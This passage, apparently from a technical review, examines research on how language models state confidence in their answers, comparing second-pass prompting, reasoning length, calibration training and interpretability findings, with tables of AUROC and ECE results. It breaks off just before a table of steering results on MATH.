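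Listing other candidate answers in the follow-up prompt also helped some models. The AUROC of the written confidence score rose from 0.670 to 0.749 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.676 to 0.777 for Llama 3.1 8B, but didn't change for Llama 3.1 70B. For several models, this gain was at least as large as the gain from asking separately. It fits the earlier finding that asking for several guesses reduces overconfidence.

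### When several answers are right

The rest of MACE has questions with two, four or six right answers. Sampling agreement works poorly on these because it treats any variation in the answers as doubt. For example, Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics. If a model asked for one winner names each man half the time, its agreement score is 0.5 even though it is never wrong. With six right answers given equally often, the score is 0.17. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help because the answers differ in meaning, so semantic entropy in the six-answer case is ln 6, or about 1.8.

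For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on those with six, while average agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The problem was worse for larger models because they can produce more of the right answers and alternate between them. Average likelihood fell less, from 77.6% to 71.0%, because right answers such as "Martin" and "Frederick" split the probability at the first token.

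A second pass should avoid this, since whether Perl won the prize doesn't depend on Reines. P(True) was roughly stable, falling only from 79.2% to 75.4%. The written number fell further, from 63.6% to 54.4%, though Wang and colleagues describe the whole family of second-pass methods as stable. Even so, agreement was the better signal when all the question types were mixed together, with an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.667 for P(True) and 0.639 for the written number.

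Their remedy was to sample 20 answers and add up all their probabilities, which raised the AUROC on the mixed questions to 0.767. The sum isn't a probability, because repeated answers can push it above 1, and it describes the question rather than any single answer. Qwen2.5 32B was an exception to the general pattern, as P(True) scored 0.770 and the new method 0.738.

### Two newer models

The models in MACE date from 2024. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer ones, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 TriviaQA questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence together, then in a second call estimated the probability that the answer was true. Both numbers therefore refer to the same answer, which removes one of the problems with the 2023 comparison. The researchers dropped one disputed question,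 about the origin of French fries.

| | DeepSeek Flash, same response | DeepSeek Flash, second call | Claude Sonnet 5, same response | Claude Sonnet 5, second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| AURC | 0.0092 | 0.0122 | 0.0092 | 0.0071 |
| ECE | 0.029 | 0.133 | 0.048 | 0.075 |
| Brier score | 0.042 | 0.132 | 0.049 | 0.061 |

Confidence scores from the second call ranked answers slightly better for Sonnet and slightly worse for DeepSeek, and calibration worsened for both. DeepSeek was right 91% of the time, but its average confidence in the second call was 78%. A second pass that lowers confidence improves calibration when the first estimate is far too high, but not when it is already about right.

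This evidence is weak because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight. Moving one error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would change AUROC by 0.11 for DeepSeek and 0.125 for Sonnet, much more than the differences of 0.036 and 0.022 between the two ways of asking. It seems that same-response confidence was already very good on these 99 questions and that any difference is too small to detect with so few.

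Meyer and colleagues also reworded the second call while keeping the answers fixed. One version was a paraphrase, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. With the original wording, Sonnet's AUROC was 0.959, compared with 0.937 when it gave its confidence in the same response. It fell to 0.927 and 0.909 with the two rewordings, so the second call's apparent advantage for Sonnet depended on the original wording.

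Agreement with three more answers did worse than either stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight were repeated in all three extra samples, including a wrong answer about where ambulances originated. Agreement also had only four possible scores, so there were many ties. Averaging it with the stated confidence gave no reliable improvement.

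Automatic matching marked seven right answers as wrong, for example rejecting "Hazell" because the reference was "James Hazell". Each would have counted as a confident error. The researchers checked by hand every answer marked wrong but not those marked right, so a few wrong answers could still be counted as right. With totals of eight and nine, even one or two would matter.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

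If same-response confidence is weak in many models, one possible reason is that the number describes the question and not the answer. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) gives an illustration in which a model answers a question with "Answer A" at 100% confidence and, on a second try, "Answer B" at 95%. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested for this directly. They kept the question fixed, inserted different answers in front of the confidence, and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible rating. They then measured how far apart two such distributions, P and Q, were:

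$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most values were close to 0 on all three sets of questions, and they changed little when one of the two answers was right and the other wrong. The cut-off of 0.1 for calling two distributions similar is lenient. For example, if a model chose the top rating 90% of the time and the next one down 10% of the time after one answer, but 55% and 45% of the time after another, the divergence would be 0.08 and the distributions would count as similar.

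In a cruder test, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and the models whose results they show still stated high confidence in it. Telling the models to consider their answer barely helped, with Gemma's AUROC on TriviaQA rising from 0.527 to 0.539.

Ignoring the answer can't fully explain such poor rankings. Some questions are much harder than others, so a score that depends only on the question can still do well. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor on questions alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. Gemma's AUROC of 0.527 means that its number also failed to reflect which questions it was likely to get wrong. Models may still contain this information, since *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found a strong confidence signal just after the answer, separate from the computation that produces the answer.

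A second pass makes the answer the subject of the question, but the model's stated confidence may still not depend on that answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model asked separately how confident it is that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and that he was born in 1990. It replies "90%" to both. They call this suggestibility, a readiness to accept a claim because someone has presented it.

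The remedy in *ADVICE* is training. The researchers took TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly when it always chose the most probable token, and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model's random samples. This gave between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs per model. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_{LM} + \max(0,\ 0.6 - JSD) + \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - (\mu_{r} - \mu_{w})\bigr) + \bigl|1 - (\mu_{r} + \mu_{w})\bigr|$$

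where μ_r and μ_w are the model's average confidence in the right and the wrong answer. The first term preserves its ability to answer questions. The second pushes the two confidence distributions apart, the third makes sure that the right answer gets the higher confidence, and the fourth pushes the two averages to add up to 1. A model with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 incurs penalties of 0.95 and 0.85 on the last two terms. With 0.9 and 0.1, they fall to 0.2 and 0.

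Training raised Gemma's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.527 to 0.774 and lowered its ECE from 0.219 to 0.062, while accuracy changed by only about a point. Confidence also fell when padding replaced the answer, as it should. The gains carried over in part to questions unlike the training data. On LogiQA, a set of logic problems, the ECE fell from 0.391 to 0.119, but the AUROC rose only from 0.509 to 0.578. Training can therefore give a large improvement without a second call, but it requires access to the model's weights, and Seo and colleagues didn't compare it with a second call.

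The training pairs also come only from questions where the model's preferred answer is right, so the model is never trained on the hardest case, which is giving low confidence to a preferred answer that is wrong. The tests did not include TruthfulQA.

Training the stated number to match correctness directly can also produce these gains, without making the model attend to its answer. *ConfTuner*, which takes this approach, ranked answers better than *ADVICE* for Gemma and for Mistral 7B on all three main sets, but worse for Llama. On SciQ, *ADVICE* raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.503 to 0.726 but also raised its ECE from 0.049 to 0.142. The untrained model's ECE was low because it gave uniformly high confidence and was right more than 90% of the time on that test.

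## Does it help if the model reasons before giving its confidence?

Several of the prompts compared so far had the model write out its reasons before it gave a number, so any gain could have come from the reasoning or from the separate question. Two studies from 2025 varied the reasoning and reached conclusions that seem to conflict but can both be at least partly right, because the studies measured different things. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma measured how well confidence ranks answers and concluded that a model's stated confidence is trustworthy only after long reasoning. Mei and colleagues measured calibration and concluded that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident.

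### Reasoning before the answer

Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. They used 125 mathematics problems from GSM8K and the 2024 AIME (a hard American high-school competition), and 145 mostly factual questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU, for a total of 270. They removed the answer options from the MMLU questions.

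The experiment varied how many tokens of reasoning the model produced before giving its answer and confidence in the same response. The software cut the reasoning off when it reached the token limit, and if the model stopped early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. For example, when asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, the model considered London, then Cambridge, then Oxford, and settled on Cambridge with 95% confidence.

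For comparison, the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning and took the most common meaning as the model's answer. Ten short answers use roughly as many tokens as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning, so the two methods use about the same compute.

| | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
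| Facts: stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts: semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics: stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics: stated confidence, with reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics: semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |
| All questions: stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All questions: stated confidence, with reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
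| All questions: semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

The results on factual questions are the most informative because accuracy barely changed, so better answers can't explain the rise in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy did slightly better, but the margins of error (0.03 and 0.04) are nearly as large as the difference. In mathematics, semantic entropy ranked answers much better, but the answers were correct much less often because the ten samples were generated without the reasoning that the problems require. Stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come close to semantic entropy there.

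With reasoning, the AUROC for all questions together (0.72) is lower than for factual or mathematical questions alone. This can happen if the same stated confidence corresponds to different accuracy in each group, for instance if answers given at 90% are right less often in mathematics than on factual questions. A developer using one threshold for both would then lose some of the benefit of reasoning.

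The stated numbers were also still much too high. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, accuracy over all questions reached 63% and AUROC reached 0.80. Average confidence was about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, which gives an overall average of

$$0.63 \times 95\% + 0.37 \times 80\% \approx 89\%$$

ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least 0.26. The model was therefore badly calibrated in the usual sense, even after reasoning had made its confidence fairly good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Podolak and Verma use "calibration quality" to describe their AUROC results, which measure only this ranking.

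### What another model can read from the trace

Podolak and Verma then tested whether the information behind the confidence was visible in the reasoning trace. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the full trace of about 3,400 tokens and listed the answers DeepSeek had considered. They turned the list into a multiple-choice question with an "unknown" option. GPT-4o-mini then read the trace again and predicted, with a single letter, which answer DeepSeek would give. They measured GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities over the letters. If the trace went back and forth between Oxford and Cambridge, for example, the entropy should be high.

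The reader model's uncertainty had little correlation with DeepSeek's stated confidence when the reader saw none of the reasoning. When it saw the full trace, its uncertainty identified wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851). Podolak and Verma take this as evidence that DeepSeek's stated confidence merely summarizes the alternatives that came up in its reasoning.

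The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a cheap outside model can get a good ranking from a long trace. It doesn't show that the model had no usable confidence signal before it reasoned. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they shared about a third of their variance (0.57² ≈ 0.32) and may have caught partly different errors. The trace also contains more than alternatives. In the museum example, the model writes that its confidence is high, which a reader could pick up directly. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to include the correct answer when it produced the list, so its own knowledge of trivia could affect the score.

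### More effort, more confidence

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from the winter of 2024–25: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. On the harder sets of questions, the models usually stated more than 85% confidence, including when they were wrong. On SimpleQA, all four answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly.

The researchers could properly adjust the amount of reasoning only in Claude and o3-mini. They ran both models at low, medium and high effort and averaged the results. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, which has multi-step yes-or-no questions, accuracy and ECE didn't change much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more.

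These results may all arise because reasoning makes models more confident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Assuming the GPQA changes are in percentage points, average confidence there must have risen by about 5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose more. Extra reasoning can't improve accuracy much on SimpleQA, because a model can't work out an obscure date it never learned, so most of the added confidence there became calibration error.

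A check on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort supports this. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. Average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. In the 2026 published version of the study, Mei and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning concentrates the model's token probabilities on the most likely path. They couldn't test this because they didn't have access to those probabilities.

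Changing the prompt had less effect than it does on models that don't reason by default. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference. Asking for five guesses, each with a confidence, lowered the calibration error of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini, much as Tian and colleagues had found with older models, but it made Claude less accurate and worse calibrated.

### How far the two studies disagree

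Reasoning can improve the ranking while worsening calibration. Suppose a model gets 30% of a hard set right, with an average confidence of 80% in its right answers and 75% in its wrong ones. After more reasoning, its answers are the same but the averages are 95% and 80%. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers has grown from 5 points to 15, which will usually raise AUROC. But overall average confidence has risen from 76.5% to 84.5%, so the model is 8 points more overconfident. Podolak and Verma would report an improvement, while Mei and colleagues, who didn't measure AUROC, would report a deterioration.

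The studies also use different baselines. The first compares reasoning with no reasoning, and most of the benefit on factual questions came within about 200 tokens. The second compares low and higher effort in the same reasoning model. A model may generate alternative answers in the first few hundred tokens and then mainly repeat the case for the answer it chose. However, this can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC on factual questions kept rising with longer budgets in the first study.

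With reasoning, DeepSeek's confidence in wrong answers fell, while o3-mini's and Claude's confidence in persistently wrong answers rose. The prompts could explain this difference, because only DeepSeek's told the model to keep reassessing its confidence and to consider what information it lacked. The models also differ, and Mei and colleagues looked only at errors that persisted at every level of effort, which are probably the hardest to correct.

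### Reasoning models on obscure facts

A third study makes the result on facts look less general. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason. That training used imitation of long reasoning traces or added reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. All the models received the same instruction to reason before giving an answer and their confidence in it.

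| | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (chat) | 10% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (imitation) | 66% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork 32B (imitation, then reinforcement) | 51% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 7% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
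| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement) | 68% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 30% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

In mathematics, training models to reason greatly improved both calibration and ranking. Skywork was less accurate than the imitation model it started from but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC, so accuracy alone doesn't explain its gains. On SimpleQA, AUROC was nearly the same for all three 32-billion-parameter models. The full-size R1 was much better calibrated than V3 but ranked its answers only slightly better.

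Podolak and Verma tested the second model in the table. Its AUROC was 0.84 on their mixture of factual questions but 0.611 on SimpleQA alone. Mixing easy and hard sets may account for part of this difference. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on all 66 TriviaQA questions in the mixture and gets 53 right, and gives 70% on all 40 SimpleQA questions and gets 3 right. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.84 for the two together, because its confidence is lower on the obscure questions. That is useful to someone who asks a mixture of questions, but it doesn't identify the false answers among the obscure ones. However, Podolak and Verma report that reasoning widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers in all five of their sources, though each source contributed few questions.

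Models trained to reason also declined to answer far fewer factual questions. On SimpleQA and FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events and questions with false premises, Qwen2.5 32B declined 2,492 times, while its imitation-trained counterpart declined 76 times. On the questions that only the imitation-trained model attempted, its accuracy was 3.7% and its ECE was 0.717, so its average confidence must have been about 75%. Zeng and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, declined more often than GPT-4o and was better calibrated, so the cause may be how developers trained the open models rather than reasoning itself.

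When a model sets the length of its own reasoning trace, a long trace is often a sign that the question was hard for it. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. This correlation doesn't show what happens when an experimenter makes a model reason for longer on the same question.

### Reviewing the reasoning afterwards

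In all these experiments, the reasoning came before the answer and could shape both the answer and the confidence. Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass that reviews the finished reasoning, which they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A fresh session received the question and the trace from the first session, then rated the original answer without proposing a new one. There were three prompts:

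- The neutral prompt had the model think about the trace and rate the answer. It included the first session's confidence.
- The fault-finding prompt also included that confidence, but had the model identify the flaws in the trace before rating the answer.
- The most severe prompt had the same instruction to find flaws but left out the first confidence, so that the model couldn't copy it.

One question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. In the first session, the model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. The confidence was lowered to 20% after a review found that the reasoning relied on rough guesses from the two men's biographies.

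Averaged over o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ECE rose slightly overall with the neutral prompt, which lowered it on GPQA and StrategyQA but raised it on SimpleQA. The fault-finding prompt lowered ECE on all three datasets, most on SimpleQA. The most severe prompt lowered it on GPQA and SimpleQA but raised it slightly on the easier StrategyQA.

The averages hide a large difference between models. Fault-finding made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident, particularly on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. A difficult chemistry question shows the contrast. Both models had answered it wrongly, and their confidence changed as follows:

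| | First session | Neutral review | Fault-finding review | Fault-finding, first confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95% | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When Claude reviewed its answers, it went through the argument again and approved nearly every step, which is the risk of including the reasoning trace in a second pass. Claude also had less to gain from a review because it was already the best calibrated of the models overall. The study doesn't establish why Claude reacted differently.

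A fall in ECE on SimpleQA is also weak evidence that a review finds errors, because lowering every rating equally would have improved calibration there too, as on MACE. On an easier set, lowering every rating would worsen calibration, which fits the result for the most severe prompt on StrategyQA. Comparing AUROC before and after the review would show whether it finds errors, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors. One of their examples does suggest that o3-mini's reviews were selective. The model kept 100% confidence under all three prompts in its correct answer that Sirius belongs to an animal constellation.

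Another example points to a possible flaw in the most severe prompt. Claude had dated a Pakistani minister's announcement to March 2019 with 40% confidence, when the right answer was June 2019. Its confidence fell to 30% with the neutral prompt, 25% with the fault-finding prompt and 10% with the most severe one. But in the review with the most severe prompt, Claude objected that the first session had never named a month. The original response ended with both the answer and the confidence, so the step that removed the confidence apparently removed the answer too. If this happened often, some of the improvement on SimpleQA came from reviewers lowering their ratings because they couldn't find an answer.

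### A second look without fault-finding

Zeng and colleagues tested a simpler second pass, in which the model answers in one turn and evaluates its confidence in the next. They call this self-reflection, although the model doesn't review its trace in a fresh session. The table gives the ECE on the two factual sets.

| | SimpleQA: same response | SimpleQA: second turn | FreshQA: same response | FreshQA: second turn |
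|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B (chat) | 0.625 | 0.515 | 0.436 | 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (chat) | 0.623 | 0.506 | 0.438 | 0.389 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.338 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.523 | 0.477 |
| DeepCoder 14B | 0.705 | 0.734 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.483 | 0.439 |
| Skywork 32B | 0.624 | 0.656 | 0.442 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.324 | 0.551 | 0.301 | 0.324 |

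On SimpleQA, the second turn improved calibration for all three chat models and worsened it for all five reasoning models. The change was small for most of the reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1's ECE rose by 0.227. If its accuracy stayed near 30%, its average confidence rose from about 62% to about 85%. On FreshQA, the second turn helped every model except DeepSeek-R1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on the questions, such as how hard they are or how many contain false premises, as some in FreshQA do.

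DeepSeek-R1's calibration on SimpleQA thus got worse in this study but improved with the fault-finding reviews of Mei and colleagues. The instruction to find faults is the most likely reason for the difference, because their neutral review also raised the average ECE on SimpleQA. But the studies also differed in their use of a fresh session and the trace, and neither study varied these one at a time. A developer who adds a second pass to a reasoning model should at least compare a neutral prompt with a critical one, since the two can move confidence in opposite directions.

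### Confidence stuck near the top of the scale

Reasoning before giving a confidence can't help much if the model almost never gives a low one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten reasoned answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from Qwen3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E2B. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the confidences for wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as those for right answers.

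One remedy is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the stated confidence c as well as on whether the answer is right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0):

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9, but only −0.04 at 0.2. The model should therefore learn to state low confidence in bad answers, but it learns only from the numbers it writes during training. Wang and colleagues show this with the gradient, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the model's raw score η_i for a particular confidence value:

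$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here π_i is the probability that the model writes the value, u_i is the average of −(c − z)² for that value, and J is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of samples and 0.30 in the other 1%. The average penalty is 0.63 for 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.30, so 0.30 is much better. But the gradient towards 0.30 is only 0.004, compared with 0.106 if the model wrote each number half the time.

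CalibSFT trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20% are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value, but it imitates the reasoning only from right answers, so that it doesn't learn bad arguments.

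The table gives averages for Qwen3 8B over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones, several of which are trivia or other factual questions.

| | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | General: AUROC | General: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Confidence reward | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
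| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then confidence reward | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Wang and colleagues write that the confidence reward alone lowers ECE without teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, citing the fact that AUROC stayed flat during training. Their benchmark results don't fully support this, since AUROC in mathematics was 0.824 with this reward and 0.719 without it. The claim better describes CalibSFT's results on the general questions, where ECE was nearly halved while AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

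They also combined CalibSFT with four other confidence-training methods, and the best of these reached an AUROC of only 0.739 on the general questions. That is slightly above the 0.71 of Yona and colleagues' simulated model, which had to withhold half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. For Gemma 4 E2B, on a set of real search queries, adding CalibSFT to the confidence reward lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.228 but raised AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.771. Gemma's stated confidence moved closer to its actual accuracy, but it was hardly any better for telling which answers were wrong.

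## Where does the stated number come from?

A second pass uses the same model that stated the first confidence, and if the prompt contains only the question and the answer, it adds no new facts. Any improvement in the estimate must therefore come from information that the model had already computed but the first number did not reflect, or from new text, such as written reasons or further sampled answers.

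There are three main accounts of how a model arrives at its number. In the readout account, the model computes an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, then states that estimate as a number. If this is correct, the estimate should exist before anyone asks for it, and changing it should change the number. A second pass by itself would recompute the same estimate, so it could only improve how the model expresses it.

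Podolak and Verma favour the view that the stated number summarizes the alternatives the model has written in its reasoning trace. If so, a number given without reasoning should be nearly useless, and a second pass should help only if the model writes or is given alternatives.

According to the imitation account, models express confidence the way people do in the training text. If so, the numbers they state should be high and round, and should depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the particular answer. A second pass would change the numbers mainly because its prompt is different.

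### A signal next to the answer

The most direct test of the readout account is *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, in which Google DeepMind researchers experimented mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered trivia questions. In a second pass, a new prompt repeated each question and answer, started a new line, and had the model choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12, so they carried some information.

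Gemma computes each token's internal state through a series of 62 layers, using only that token and the ones before it. In this prompt, the newline after the answer comes before the instruction to rate confidence, so its state can't depend on that instruction. If the newline's state contains confidence information that the model later uses, the model must have computed that information before processing the instruction.

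The researchers tested this by changing the newline's state in several ways. They subtracted the average state for answers with the lowest ratings from the average for answers with the highest. Adding this difference to the newline's state on other questions raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The change worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, where the model is about to write its rating. This order is expected if the information moves from the newline to the colon. The same change had no effect at the token right after the newline.

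Next, they replaced the tokens of confidently rated answers with an uninformative average, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring only the newline's original state, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none.

They also moved the newline's state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the state must carry information about confidence, not only about the answer's content.

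The last experiments cut connections that let one token use information from another. Cutting the final colon's direct connections to the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting an irrelevant connection did. With a very short prompt, cutting the colon's connection to the newline changed about 21% of ratings. The same cut had no such effect with the full prompt, probably because more than a hundred tokens of instructions also passed the information along.

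The newline is an important route but not the only one. When no later token could draw on the answer, 70% of ratings changed. Letting only the newline draw on it reduced this to 40%. The researchers describe the stored signal as the dominant mechanism but do not rule out others.

They also compared the signal with answer likelihood. Six measures of likelihood together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the newline's state explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just using the probability of its words. But the 38% is variation in the ratings, not in correctness, and length-normalized likelihood predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Some of what the signal adds may therefore be consistent bias.

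The study's claim that models compute confidence while they answer also needs qualifying, because the experiments examined the model as it read its answers back. A model computes the same state for a token whether it wrote or received the token, if all the preceding text is identical. In this study the preceding text differed slightly, because the prompt that produced the answers had the confidence instructions at the start. Reading the answer back is still the relevant case for judging a second pass. The model recreates the signal from the question and answer, and without further text it has no new evidence.

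The researchers repeated some of the tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Restoring or swapping the newline's state worked as before, but replacing it with an average had no effect. Confidence information was present along the whole reasoning trace and increased towards its end, so the model could presumably get the information from the trace. This gives some support to the summary account, although the information needn't be a tally of the alternatives in the trace.

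In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) followed this up by having models check and then correct their answers. Stated confidence was a far better predictor than token probabilities of which errors the models would detect, and adding the newline's state improved the prediction. The state also predicted which errors the models could fix, but stated confidence did not. The stated number therefore seems to leave out some of the information in the signal.

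### Two directions at right angles

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) offer an explanation for the size of this loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, they fitted two weighted sums of the numbers in the model's internal state. One predicted the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model got right, using a prompt that only asked for a solution. The other predicted stated confidence, using a prompt that asked how likely the model was to solve the problem and told it not to try. On new questions, the sums explained up to 55% of the variation in Qwen's accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence.

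The weights in each sum define a direction in the space of internal states. The cosine of the angle between two directions a and b is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For Qwen, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which means an angle of about 88 degrees or more. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it writes the number.

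The right angle is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular weights also don't guarantee unrelated predictions. If h is the internal state and Σ is the covariance of its components across questions, the correlation between the two sums is

$$corr(a\cdot h,\; b\cdot h) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma\, b}}$$

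Suppose two components have a correlation of 0.9 and each of two weighted sums uses a different one. The weight vectors are perpendicular, but the sums also have a correlation of 0.9. Miao and Ungar checked for shared structure by extracting ten directions for each quantity. The average angles were between 76 and 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets of directions. This makes a hidden common direction unlikely, but the angles still don't account for how the states vary.

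Another measurement in the same study gave a milder result. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average state for low confidence from the average state for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine between the two resulting directions reached 0.26, so they partly agreed. When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the model's assessment of its confidence.

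Their prompt doesn't support that interpretation. They told the model to state its confidence first and then solve the problem, and they report using internal states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem afterwards. The reversal can't explain why confidence stated after reasoning is often too high.

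### Steering the number towards accuracy

Miao and Ungar then steered the stated number by changing the model's internal state. They asked for confidence with eleven versions of the prompt, from very cautious to very confident, and computed how the internal state differed between high and low ratings of the same question. While the model wrote its rating, they added a multiple of this difference to its internal state. On TriviaQA, Llama's average confidence was 48% without steering, 88% with the strongest upward setting and 18% with the strongest downward one. Qwen's moved less, from 61% up to 68% or down to 46%.

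To improve calibration, the researchers chose a separate steering strength for each question. They used the fitted sum for accuracy to predict how often the model would solve the problem, then chose the strength that had produced that level of confidence on a validation set. If the model would normally state 90% on a problem with a predicted accuracy of 40%, steering lowered the stated number towards 40%. The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems.

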